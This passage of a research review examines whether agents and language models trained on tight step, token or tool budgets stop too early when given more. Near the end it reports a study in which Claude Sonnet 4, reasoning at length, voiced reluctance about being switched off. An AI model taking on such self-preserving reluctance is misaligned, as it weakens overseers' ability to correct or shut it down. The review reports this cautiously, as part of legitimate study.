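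In this experiment, the researchers actually moved agents from less time to more, and compared them with agents that had ample time from the start. The result rests on eight agents of each kind, with 100 games each. It is probably the clearest case of carry-over among these experiments, although the effect was moderate and the agents still ate some apples. The agents did not carry over haste. The game gave them no clock, so the longer limit probably mattered only because it let them outlive the monsters.

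The agents from the 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those from the 200-step games, even though they too played for twice as long as in training. A 100-step game had been long enough for them to experience a world without monsters, so, as with the hopping robot, the extra time led to nothing new and did no harm.

Tree Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' games, moves in the opposite direction, from abundance to scarcity. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops on a grid that holds up to ten. New trees are more likely to appear when more are standing. Under the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent never stops learning, and the grid is never reset.

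At first the agent was so clumsy that trees were always plentiful, and chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared most of its grids completely and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when there were more than six trees. If the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, a cleared forest never grew back.

Tree Gridworld therefore doesn't directly test what happens when constraints loosen. Its result is consistent with the earlier tool-call example, in which wasteful habits did more harm when resources became scarce than frugal habits did when they became plentiful, though that result is likely in an environment where the forest can collapse. The agent recovered only because it was still learning, and with frozen weights it would have kept clearing the forest.

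### Agents from poor and rich worlds

A different approach is to train separate agents under different degrees of scarcity and compare what they learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) does this with Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes its rival after two hits. The only benefit of removing the rival is having the apples to oneself.

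After 40 million steps of training, agents fired the beam much more often in worlds where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. Where apples were most plentiful, even the most far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack. Apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, so an agent gained nothing by removing its rival.

These agents learned aggression under scarcity, but the main experiment didn't test whether they would have kept it in a richer world, because each pair stayed where it had trained. Leibo and colleagues came close to testing this when they played peaceful agents from rich worlds and aggressive agents from poor worlds against each other at different levels of apple supply. But they reported only the scores, which they used to classify the game as a prisoner's dilemma or something else. They could have measured carry-over directly by reporting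 how often the aggressive agents fired when apples were plentiful.

There is some reason to expect that agents trained with scarce apples would have kept firing at rivals once apples became plentiful. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and larger networks learned to do it more readily than small ones. An agent that learned this skill under scarcity would still have it afterward, but might stop using it if it adjusts to the apple supply. Researchers still use the game, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for instance, has apples grow back on a fixed 25-step timer, so there is no variation in abundance to study.

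Agents that practise across a range of conditions seem to adjust well within that range. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents in a simulated field with two patches of food. A patch yields less the longer the agent stays and refills when the agent goes to the other one, so the agent has to decide when to leave. According to the marginal value theorem, a standard result in biology, it should leave when the patch's yield falls below the average for the whole environment. The environment is richer when the patches are close together, so the agent should leave sooner.

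The agents stayed about 9.6 steps longer in a patch for each extra metre between patches, or almost 60 steps longer at 12 metres than at 6. On average they left after about 122 steps, when a patch was yielding some 30% of what it had at the start. But the test distances, 6 to 12 metres, fell within the training range of 5 to 12. The agents were therefore tested in both poorer and richer environments, but never in one richer than those they had trained in.

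The agents stayed in each patch about 16 steps longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem. This was mostly due to discounting, because the training method made the agents value immediate food over later food. When Wispinski and colleagues accounted for that, the average difference shrank to less than one step, well within the margin of error. Someone looking for carry-over could easily have attributed the long stays to scarcity in training, since staying longer is the right habit when food is scarce.

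The agents in both of these studies learned from reward, whereas those in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) evolved through selection. A large grid held plants and hundreds of simulated animals, each with a very small neural network. An animal that kept its energy up for long enough produced a slightly mutated copy of itself, and one that ran out of energy for long enough died. Plants spread from neighbouring plants, so eating all of them in one place reduced the food available there later. Over a million steps, the world went from early abundance to scarcity and then through repeated swings as the population rose and fell.

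The researchers then put 50 of the evolved animals, one at a time, into small test worlds with different amounts of food. They measured greediness by checking whether an animal ate any food during each 20-step stretch in which it could see some. Nine of the 50 were less greedy where food was dense, and the other 41 showed no significant difference.

It's hard to say whether the nine animals that showed restraint behaved better than the 41 that didn't. In the world where they evolved, leaving some plants uneaten let the plants spread. Nothing grew back in the test worlds, so the nine gained nothing from their restraint. If anything, they were the ones showing a habit from their old environment, one suited to regrowth more than to scarcity. When the researchers allowed reproduction in the food-rich test, the animals ate more as newcomers appeared, then slowed down again.

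This isn't a test of scarcity-trained agents either, because the population had lived through both plenty and scarcity. At most, it suggests that experience of both can produce some agents that tell them apart. Even that evidence comes mainly from a close analysis of one simulation, and three of the five simulations ended in collapse.

### Extra time to think

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull them, so one careless move can make a level impossible. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a type of recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban unusually well. A recurrent network carries information forward from one step to the next.

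Researchers can give such a network more test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses on a task, by making it stand still at the start of a level. During these "thinking steps" it keeps processing the same picture. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports a 4.7% improvement in the network's solve rate when it receives the first picture ten times. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar test on levels harder than those in training, where the agent also solved more levels when given up to five thinking steps.

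*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) examines what happens inside the network. In the cases where extra thinking time helped, the network had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and six thinking steps prevented the mistake. The researchers could also read a rough plan from the network's internal activity. The plan was inaccurate at first, but it quickly came to predict the network's actions better as thinking time increased.

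These tests give an agent more of a resource than it would normally use, with no further training, and produce a modest gain. They also show that an agent able to use extra computation doesn't always choose to. The network can wait without being forced to, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* notes that it often pauses for a few steps before acting, while its plan is changing fastest. Forced pauses still help, so on some levels it must be starting too soon.

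This is underuse, but it may not be a mistake by the standards of the network's training. If later rewards counted for less, as they usually do in reinforcement learning, then waiting was penalized, and a network could do better overall by saving a few steps on every easy level, even if it occasionally failed a hard one. Like the searching agent that stopped after seven tool calls, it may have learned a stopping point that was right under a penalty that no longer applies. This could be tested by comparing it with a network trained throughout with no penalty for thinking steps. If that network waited longer without being made to and solved the same extra levels, the early pushes would count as carry-over. If it started pushing just as soon, the cause would be that such networks are poor at judging when they have thought enough.

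## Training language models on short budgets

None of the networks in the Sokoban tests had trained with time to spare. Experiments on language models come closer to that comparison, because researchers have trained copies of one model on different budgets and then given every copy the same, larger budget. The results support the prediction that training on a tight budget makes a model stop too early. They also show that a generous budget can harm training in a different way, so the copy trained on the largest budget isn't always the best at using a larger one later.

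### How a cap turns a good attempt into a bad one

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. In reinforcement learning it usually makes several attempts at each problem, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Developers also cap the length of each attempt. If an attempt hits the cap, it has no final answer, so it scores 0 however promising the working was.

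Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Three quickly reach the right answer, two quickly reach a wrong one, and three would need 6,000 tokens to reach the right one. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

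| Attempts | Signal with a 4,000-token cap | Signal with an 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| Three short and right | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| Two short and wrong | −0.77 | −1.73 |
| Three long and eventually right | −0.77 | +0.58 |

Under the lower cap, training treats the long attempts the same as wrong ones, even though those attempts would count as successes if the cap were doubled.

Punishing failure can make a model's answers longer. When a model stops at a wrong answer, the update makes it less likely to stop there next time and more likely to continue, often by writing "Wait" and checking again. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that this pressure lengthened answers on a number puzzle where the model could check its own work. When they rewarded success without punishing failure, the length of answers and the number of attempts in each stopped growing. A low cap on length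 works against this pressure because it punishes longer attempts too.

### One model, three caps

Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on easy maths problems with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. They then tested the three versions on AIME 2025, a difficult American school competition, with budgets of up to 32,000 tokens.

The 4,000-token model had the best score of the three at 4,000 tokens, but it gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. It tended to stop early with a wrong answer. The 8,000-token model made the best use of larger budgets and kept improving up to about 24,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, it even beat the 16,000-token model, though it had trained with only half as many.

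The 4,000-token result is good evidence of both carry-over and underuse, because the extra tokens were really available and a copy of the same model trained under a different cap could use them. A developer could easily miss the problem, since this model ranks first when tested at its training budget.

The problem may be common. Setlur and colleagues also tested ten open reasoning models on AIME 2025 and found that most improved very little between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. But the models differed in many other ways, so these results can't establish that training caps were the cause. The models with extra reinforcement learning didn't extrapolate much better than one that had only learned to imitate another model's worked solutions.

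### Guessing, checking and the *pᵏ* model

Setlur and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of reasoning. A language model makes up to *k* guesses at an answer, each wrong with probability *p*, and stops as soon as it recognises a right one. If the guesses are independent, it fails with probability *pᵏ*. The earlier tool-call example used the same arithmetic, but here the model can recognise when it has succeeded.

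Training can reduce failures by lowering *p*, the chance that each guess fails, or by raising *k*, the number of guesses. A tight cap rules out raising *k*, so training under one can improve a model's guesses but leave it in the habit of making too few when the cap rises. Suppose a model starts with *p* = 0.8 and has room for three guesses, so it fails 51% of the time. Training under the cap might lower *p* to 0.7, which cuts failures to 34%. If the cap then rises but the model still stops after three guesses, it will still fail 34% of the time. With ten guesses, it would fail just 3% of the time. Even a model with *p* = 0.8 would fail only 11% of the time if it had learned to make ten guesses.

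The researchers simulated a version of this with a program that could choose among 100 guesses, one of them right, or stop. They set it up to favour stopping. When they punished failure, its average attempt grew from 15 guesses to 45. Once it had found the right guess often enough, it learned to make that guess directly, and its attempts became shorter again. When they used rewards alone, neither the length of its attempts nor its success rate improved.

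The formula assumes that the model checks its answers perfectly. If a model can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, more guesses won't help, so extra budget helps only a model that verifies answers better than it generates them. To test this, Setlur and colleagues trained another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on two kinds of arithmetic. In the Countdown game, the player combines given numbers to hit a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. Finding 3 × 5 + 9 may take many tries, but checking it is quick. Models trained on this game with caps of about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at test budgets 8 to 16 times as large.

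Multiplying two five-digit numbers is different, since the obvious way to check the answer is to do the multiplication again. Here a 16-fold increase in the test budget raised accuracy by 2% at most. The researchers then showed the model worked examples with checks of each intermediate step, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Its answers grew longer and it made better use of extra tokens. Stronger models wrote the examples, however, so the improvement may not be due to checking alone.

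These results make underuse harder to diagnose. A model that gains nothing from a larger budget may have learned to stop early, or it may be unable to improve its answers with more tokens. For the multiplication model, extra tokens had a shadow price close to zero, so it lost almost nothing by leaving them unused.

### The same cap can be tight or loose

A cap of 8,000 tokens is ample for an easy problem but may be far too low for a hard one. Setlur and colleagues compared a model trained only on easy problems with one trained on easy, medium and hard problems, both at 8,000 tokens. On a mixed test at that same budget, the model with the mixed training scored 58.9% against 54.3% for the other. But on AIME 2025 at 32,000 tokens, the model trained only on easy problems did best.

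This is surprising because AIME problems resemble the hard training problems, which included a few from earlier years of AIME. The likely explanation is that the length cap was too low for the hard problems. The model's natural attempts at them often exceeded the cap, so training pushed it towards short answers. Here, the habit of stopping early seems to have hurt more than practice on similar problems helped.

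The remedy in *e3* is a curriculum, a planned sequence of training stages, that raises the difficulty and the cap together. The model trained on easy problems at 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones at 16,000. To choose the cap *B* for each stage, the researchers suggest taking the smallest reasonable value that satisfies

*J*(2*B*) ≤ 1.2 × *J*(*B*)

where *J* is the current model's score on that stage's problems. In other words, the cap is high enough when doubling it would raise the score by no more than a fifth. The rule looks for a point where the cap has almost stopped binding, without paying for more room than that.

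After both stages, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025, another competition. The model also kept improving between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Forcing a model to continue by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped gave smaller gains.

The 8.3-point rise on AIME probably overstates the curriculum's effect. The starting score is for Qwen3-1.7B before any of this training, so the rise includes the general benefit of more training. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two and a half problems. Training that raised only the difficulty or only the cap did worse than the curriculum, which is better evidence that the curriculum helped. However, the model was small and nearly all the problems were mathematical.

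### Agents that run out of steps

An agent that uses tools also has a budget for the number of steps it may take. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web-browsing agents on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other sites. The agents used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and trained on 750 tasks with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The researchers tested them on 62 other tasks with a limit of 30 steps, although most WebArena tasks need only about six.

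The 5-step agent learned quickly at first but got worse as training went on. In the test, it often quit early despite having many more steps available. Agents with longer limits did better on a complicated content-management site, but the limit made little difference on a forum modelled on Reddit, presumably because it seldom constrained the agents there.

This training method didn't penalize long attempts. It discarded failures and trained the agent to imitate its own successes. With a limit of five steps, the agent can't succeed in ten, so it never gets an example of persistence leading to success. Early stopping can therefore develop even without the penalties in the GRPO example. But Shen and colleagues also note that the five-step limit produced fewer and shorter successes to learn from. Some of the decline may come from this shortage of data.

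Two later studies varied the step limit but are less informative about the effect of loosening it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. With a limit of five turns, training was fairly stable but soon reached a ceiling. They found that raising the limit at test time improved all the models they tried, including ones they hadn't trained. That test didn't compare agents trained under different limits, so it can't show whether five-turn training teaches an agent to quit early.

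In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested training limits from 10 to 80 steps. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, a 7-billion-parameter model's score for the best of eight attempts rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30. Raising the limit to 60 made no consistent difference. On BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, scores levelled off between limits of 20 and 50. These plateaus show roughly where the limit stops constraining the model during training. The researchers don't clearly state how many steps the models trained on short limits were allowed in the final tests, so low scores could reflect either a habit learned in training or too few steps in the tests.

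### Why starting with plenty can also fail

If training with tight limits causes bad habits, one solution is to use generous limits from the start. Shen and colleagues tried this at a larger scale, with about 128,000 practice tasks for WebVoyager, a benchmark based on real websites, and 11,000 for WebArena.

| Training limit | Success on WebVoyager | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
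| 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| 10 steps, rising to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

After training at 30 steps, the agent browsed aimlessly and scored more than ten points lower on WebVoyager than it did with no training.

Training scores each attempt only once, at the end. If the agent succeeds after 30 steps, all 30 get credit, including any that were useless or lucky. In the smaller experiment, the 20-step agent at first learned to associate success with going back and clicking on random links, and it took several rounds of training to recover. A short limit prevents much of this, because an agent that succeeds in five steps can't have wasted many of them, so most of the credit goes to actions that helped.

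Xi and colleagues saw a more dramatic failure, in which agents limited to ten turns led early in training but then collapsed in performance. Long token budgets seem to cause similar trouble, since Setlur and colleagues attribute their 16,000-token model's poor performance to the noisier training signal from long attempts.

How many training steps are too many per attempt depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 50 steps did better on AppWorld than one trained with 15, averaging 31% against 21%. On BFCL, the 50-step model did worse, scoring 60% against 67%, and its training became unstable. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

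These failures complicate the direct test that the keys-and-chests experiment came close to. A comparison group trained with ample resources works well in a game whose episodes are short and take little compute. But a language model trained on a generous budget may perform poorly for other reasons, and comparing a scarcity-trained model with it could hide a real case of underuse. In *e3*, the model trained on the middle budget was a better comparison.

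Training with generous budgets may still work. Pu and colleagues' model, for example, trained with 50 turns and still improved when it had 100. The models in these studies had at most 14 billion parameters and mostly learned from one score per attempt. For small models with simple rewards like these, a period of scarcity early in training appears to help if it doesn't last too long.

### Raising the limit during training

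The best agent in the table above trained with a limit of 10 steps, then 20, then 30. Shen and colleagues had also tried adding one step at a time in a smaller experiment. After ten rounds of training, the faster schedule reached 32.25% on WebArena and the slower one 29.50%. They suggest that early access to longer attempts stops the agent from settling into shortcuts. But the slower schedule had only reached about 20 steps after those ten rounds, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pace or the final limit made the difference.

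As its step limit rose, the agent at first used fewer and fewer steps, but once the limit reached 30 it used more, searching the web and backtracking more often. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the agent had to find an apple pie recipe with good ratings and a stated baking temperature. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it had found. After training with the longer limit, it learned to go back to the list and try others. An agent whose limit stayed at 10 steps kept shortening its attempts throughout training. At least in this case, further training with a higher limit could undo a habit learned under a tight one.

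The new habits lowered scores on some sites. The agent with the rising limit scored 48% on Amazon tasks and 45% on GitHub tasks, compared with 74% and 71% for the 10-step agent. It sometimes left a site for a general web search instead of using the site's own filters, and then strayed from the task.

Xi and colleagues also raised the turn limit in stages. In all five of their environments, their 7-billion-parameter agent did better than one trained in the ordinary way. Its score rose from 34.0% to 38.3% on the search questions, from 50.5% to 57.0% on a set of simulated science experiments, and only from 89% to 91% on a crafting game.

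With a fixed schedule, someone still has to guess how high the limit should go. *Elastic Horizon* replaces the guess with a rule based on the agent's recent successes. The program finds the length that 90% of those successes fall within, adds ten steps, and moves the limit a tenth of the way towards the result. If the current limit and the 90% length are both 15 steps, the target is 25 and the next limit is 16. The limit climbs in stages because no success can be longer than the current limit. Zhang and colleagues started one run at 10 steps and another at 50, and both settled within the range where performance levels off.

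Without the extra ten steps, the limit shrank to about 7 and success on AppWorld fell to 15%, compared with 39% for the full method. An agent under a tight limit can only succeed at tasks it finishes in a few steps, so a program that sets the limit from those successes alone will set it too low. Developers could make the same mistake by hand if they set the budget to the number of steps their agent typically uses.

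The adaptive rule had the best average scores in the paper, but its lead was sometimes small. On AppWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.5% with the rule and 37.3% with a version of Shen and colleagues' schedule, and repeated runs of each method typically varied by two or three points. The rule also seems sensitive to the number of extra steps, with success rates of 12% for five, 39% for ten and 26% for fifteen. These gaps are much larger than the variation between runs, although Zhang and colleagues describe such gaps as comparable to it.

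### Rewarding length, or rewarding progress

Developers can also keep the cap and change what they reward. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, argue that language models are biased against long answers even without a cap. If a model has at least a fixed chance *ε* of stopping at every token, the probability that it produces *L* tokens is at most (1 − *ε*)^(*L* − 1). With a one-in-a-thousand chance at each token, only about one attempt in 3,000 would reach 8,000 tokens. Real models hardly ever stop in the middle of a sentence, so the example exaggerates the difficulty. But if the bias is real, some early stopping that looks like carry-over may have a cause other than scarcity.

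Wang and colleagues set each problem a target length somewhat above that of the model's original answer. A wrong answer shorter than the target loses reward in proportion to the shortfall, at a rate of 0.1 per 3,000 missing tokens. A correct answer can be any length, so the reward doesn't encourage padding it. With this reward alone, accuracy improved, but the model filled some of the extra length by repeating itself. The researchers therefore added a penalty for using the same run of ten tokens more than ten times.

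Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with a cap of 8,192 tokens and tested with 32,000, scored 20.5% on AIME 2025 with an ordinary accuracy reward and a training method called GSPO. With a length reward and a repetition penalty, it scored 26.7%. The first version levelled off or got worse as the test budget grew past its usual length, while the second kept improving. Since both had the same cap, the cap alone can't determine how well a model uses a larger budget. A second stage of training at 12,000 tokens raised the score from 26.7% to 27.9%.

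Longer reasoning helps only if the model uses the extra length well, and the length reward didn't improve every score. With GRPO in place of GSPO, it raised the average over five maths tests from 43.6% to 46.9%, but the AIME 2025 score fell from 18.7% to 16.4%.

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reward useful reasoning more directly. They warn that training a model to succeed in the fewest tokens can make it commit to an answer too soon. Their method divides the model's reasoning into segments, estimates the chance of a correct final answer before and after each one, and gives a bonus to segments that raise that chance. They aim for a "budget-agnostic" model, which makes steady progress for as long as it runs and so doesn't need to know its budget in advance.

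In experiments by Qu and colleagues, training with a progress bonus improved accuracy two to three times as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and the models needed about a third fewer tokens. The token savings matter because a length reward could replace a habit of stopping early with a habit of going on too long. A progress bonus gives the model a reason to continue only while continuing helps. Qu and colleagues also report steadier progress at up to twice the training budget, a modest extension compared with the 16-fold increases in the Countdown experiment.

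## Tests that give finished models more budget

Tests that raise a finished model's limits are easy to set up, and they can include commercial models whose training outsiders can't repeat. But each test compares a model only with itself under different limits, so it can't establish whether tight limits in training caused the results.

A model's score may stay flat when its budget grows because it doesn't use the extra budget (underuse) or because it uses it and gains nothing (waste). A larger budget may also change the model's behavior in ways that can matter even if the score doesn't change.

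### A search agent that stops at fourteen

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent web research to answer. Agents could run searches, which return short snippets, or open whole pages, with a separate call limit for each tool. The researchers also built a Budget Tracker, which adds a message after each tool result stating how many calls remain. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

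| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Ordinary | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| Ordinary | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the limit from 10 to 30 calls added about six searches per question but barely improved accuracy, so those searches were mostly wasted. Raising it from 30 to 100 added only half a search per question. With a limit of 50, the agent used every call on fewer than 1% of questions, so almost all budget beyond that would go unused. Accuracy rose by two points between 30 and 100, but the 100-call score varied by about 1.2 points between runs, so some of that gain may be noise.

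With the tracker, the agent did as well with 10 calls per tool as the ordinary agent did with 100, and it kept improving at larger limits, where the ordinary agent had levelled off. At 100 calls, the agent with the tracker scored 14.6%, and the tracker raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 12.2% to 14.0%.

Unused budget alone doesn't prove that an agent should have made more calls, but Liu and colleagues also tried telling the agent, whenever it proposed an answer, that it still had budget and should look at other sources. The ordinary agent's accuracy rose before reaching a new plateau, so at least some of the unused calls had been worth making.

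Their larger system, BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), provides better evidence. It keeps a checklist of what the agent has tried and checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. The agent then continues, starts again with a different approach or accepts the answer, depending on the result and the remaining budget. With the same model and a limit of 100, BATS scored 24.6%. It used 87 searches, opened 14 pages and cost about $1.10 per question.

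Some of that gain came from the extra calls, not just from the planning and checking. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of BATS that stopped at the first answer to pass its checks, and it scored 18.7%, about six points lower than the version that used the leftover budget for further attempts. That difference is a fair estimate of what an agent loses by settling for its first plausible answer.

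These results don't show that scarce training caused the early stopping, because they don't include a comparison like the one in *e3* between copies of the model trained under different caps. The ordinary Gemini agent also received no running count of its budget, so it may have underused the budget because it didn't know how much was left, rather than because of a habit carried over from training. Or its training may have rewarded it for answering as soon as it had something plausible, even without a budget limit.

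### Information, advice and limits that really bind

The tracker's first message also contained advice. The advice was to run three to five varied searches at once and open two or three promising pages when at least 70% of the budget was left, and to run a single, tightly focused search when less than 30% was left. Any of this might help even an agent that didn't know its budget, so the tracker's success doesn't show that the agent lacked only information.

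The advice may matter, because Lamb and colleagues' models saw their budget at every turn and largely ignored it unless training also rewarded them for staying within it. Liu and colleagues could separate the effects by giving one group of agents only the count and another only the advice. A count might even make some models hurry, as in context anxiety, though the overall scores here don't show this.

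Two further experiments in the same paper show that the effect of a larger budget depends heavily on whether the model was reaching the old limit. One used 114 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, completed 59.0% of them and used an average of 6.59 tool calls, whether the limit was 30 calls or 50.

The other used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with Gemini 3 Flash. Here the agent was running out.

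| Limit on tool calls | Solved without tracker | Calls used | Solved with tracker | Calls used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 55.4% | 45.7 |
| 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | – | – |
| 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 70.0% | 55.1 |

Without the tracker, twenty more calls added 26 points, so there is little sign that agents underused their budget at these limits. At a limit of 50, the tracker added almost 19 points while the number of calls stayed about the same. Agents without it were probably often cut off halfway through a repair, while agents that could see how much budget remained finished something in time. If so, the tracker helped agents ration a scarce budget, which is a different skill from using an abundant one.

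### Steps that add nothing

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games in which an agent experiments until it can explain hidden rules. In one, the agent walks around a grid to work out what each of five letters does. For instance, landing on an A earns two points if the number of steps so far is divisible by three, and otherwise loses one. In another, it works out how a machine transforms sequences of letters, and in the third, how an alien species with three copies of each gene passes on its traits.

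GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, was tested with between 25 and 150 steps, with 32 runs at each setting. On the grid, its average score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In the genetics game, it did best with 25 steps and got worse with more. On the letter sequences, it did badly throughout, with a best score of 4.08 at 75 steps.

The fall on the grid is weak evidence of harm. A correct rule is worth 20 points, and even the peak was only about a third of that, while the drop was less than a twentieth. The decline in the genetics game is more interesting because it began so early.

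The agent had to take all its steps before it could submit an answer, so these runs test whether it can do anything useful with forced steps. They can't show whether it would underuse its budget if it were free to stop. Luo and colleagues conclude that too much information overwhelms the model, but some of the decline may be due to lost results. Their harness kept only the latest 200 messages, and at the largest budgets the agent averaged about 250 tool calls on the grid and 350 in the genetics game, so it was losing its earliest results.

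Their remedy fits that explanation. When the history approaches the model's context limit, the harness clears it and prompts the agent to reread its notes. Luo and colleagues report that this change made extra steps more useful. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of interactive puzzles. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing the history when it grew too long roughly tripled the score, with a sixth of the output tokens. The harness may therefore cause much of what looks like a model wasting its budget.

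Luo and colleagues also let agents decide when to stop, and this time underuse appeared. On the letter sequences, Qwen3-235B made about 25 tool calls when free to stop, compared with 99 when it had to take 50 steps, and its score fell by 6.44 points. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about four points in each of the other two games. It seems to have benefited from being allowed to stop, since it made fewer tool calls when it had the choice (33 instead of 69 in the genetics game). The researchers interpret the improvement as a sign that the fixed limit had been too tight, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in tool calls.

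Another common way to use a larger budget is to run the whole agent several times and combine the answers. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On FEVER, where the agent checks factual claims against evidence, a majority vote over three runs tripled token use and raised accuracy only from 62.2% to 63.3%. On HotPotQA, which needs facts from several documents, the same method also tripled token use but gained six points.

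Repeated runs often make the same failed search, and each run uses tokens on the tool results again. On school maths problems, which hardly involve tools, a single review of the finished working raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% with 28% more tokens. The same review added only about one point on each of the tool-based tests, where it can't find evidence that the agent never looked up.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

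In the tests so far, the usual downside of a larger budget has been wasted money. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy, and built several. In the simplest, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, then reads some irrelevant statements about probability, and is finally asked how many fruits it has, which is always two.

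They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they used prompts ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", along with a stated number of tokens. In the natural version, they mentioned no budget, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered without reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distractions were code. In the natural version, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions. The models often reached the simple answer while reasoning, then returned to the irrelevant numbers as if they had to use everything in the question.

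The DeepSeek R1 result is the most dramatic, but it is weak evidence about larger budgets because nobody gave the model a larger budget in the natural version. Some of its answers ran longer than others, perhaps because it was already confused. When Gema and colleagues asked it to reason for longer, its accuracy on these questions stayed about the same. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both versions, which is much better evidence that extra reasoning lowered accuracy.

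Longer reasoning could also change what a model relied on. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, it at first emphasized hours of study, which predicted grades well. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were not good predictors. Including eight or sixteen worked examples in the prompt largely prevented this shift.

Gema and colleagues had to design these tasks specially. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant information added, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Some models improved on the trick questions, and OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the fruit questions. The results show that extra reasoning can do harm, but not that it usually does.

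The researchers also asked models how they felt about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 chose answers accepting it 60% of the time when it reasoned a little and 47% when it reasoned a lot. With no reasoning, it tended to deny having any preference about being switched off. When it reasoned at length, it described reluctance and wondered whether that reluctance was real. Over a similar range of reasoning lengths, o3 became slightly more accepting, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 hardly changed.

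The test has no correct answers, so this is a change in behaviour rather than a drop in accuracy. The change is in what the model wrote about itself on a multiple-choice test, which is very different from resisting a shutdown. Gema and colleagues highlighted this test because its trend was clear, while most of their other safety tests gave flat or noisy results. With 15 such tests and nine models, a few trends could appear by chance. Still, a developer who checked Claude Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have missed this trend.

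### Current models with days to work

Most of those models date from 2025, and newer ones can work on a single problem for days. Larger budgets do help some of them. On FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro rose with more computation and data, according to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026).

Others stop improving well before the time runs out. *ResearchGym* (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each of five machine-learning research tasks, with up to 24 hours per run. Its performance levelled off after about nine hours. The agent beat the starting methods in only one of the 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the original human paper's solution. A plateau like this could be underuse or waste, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

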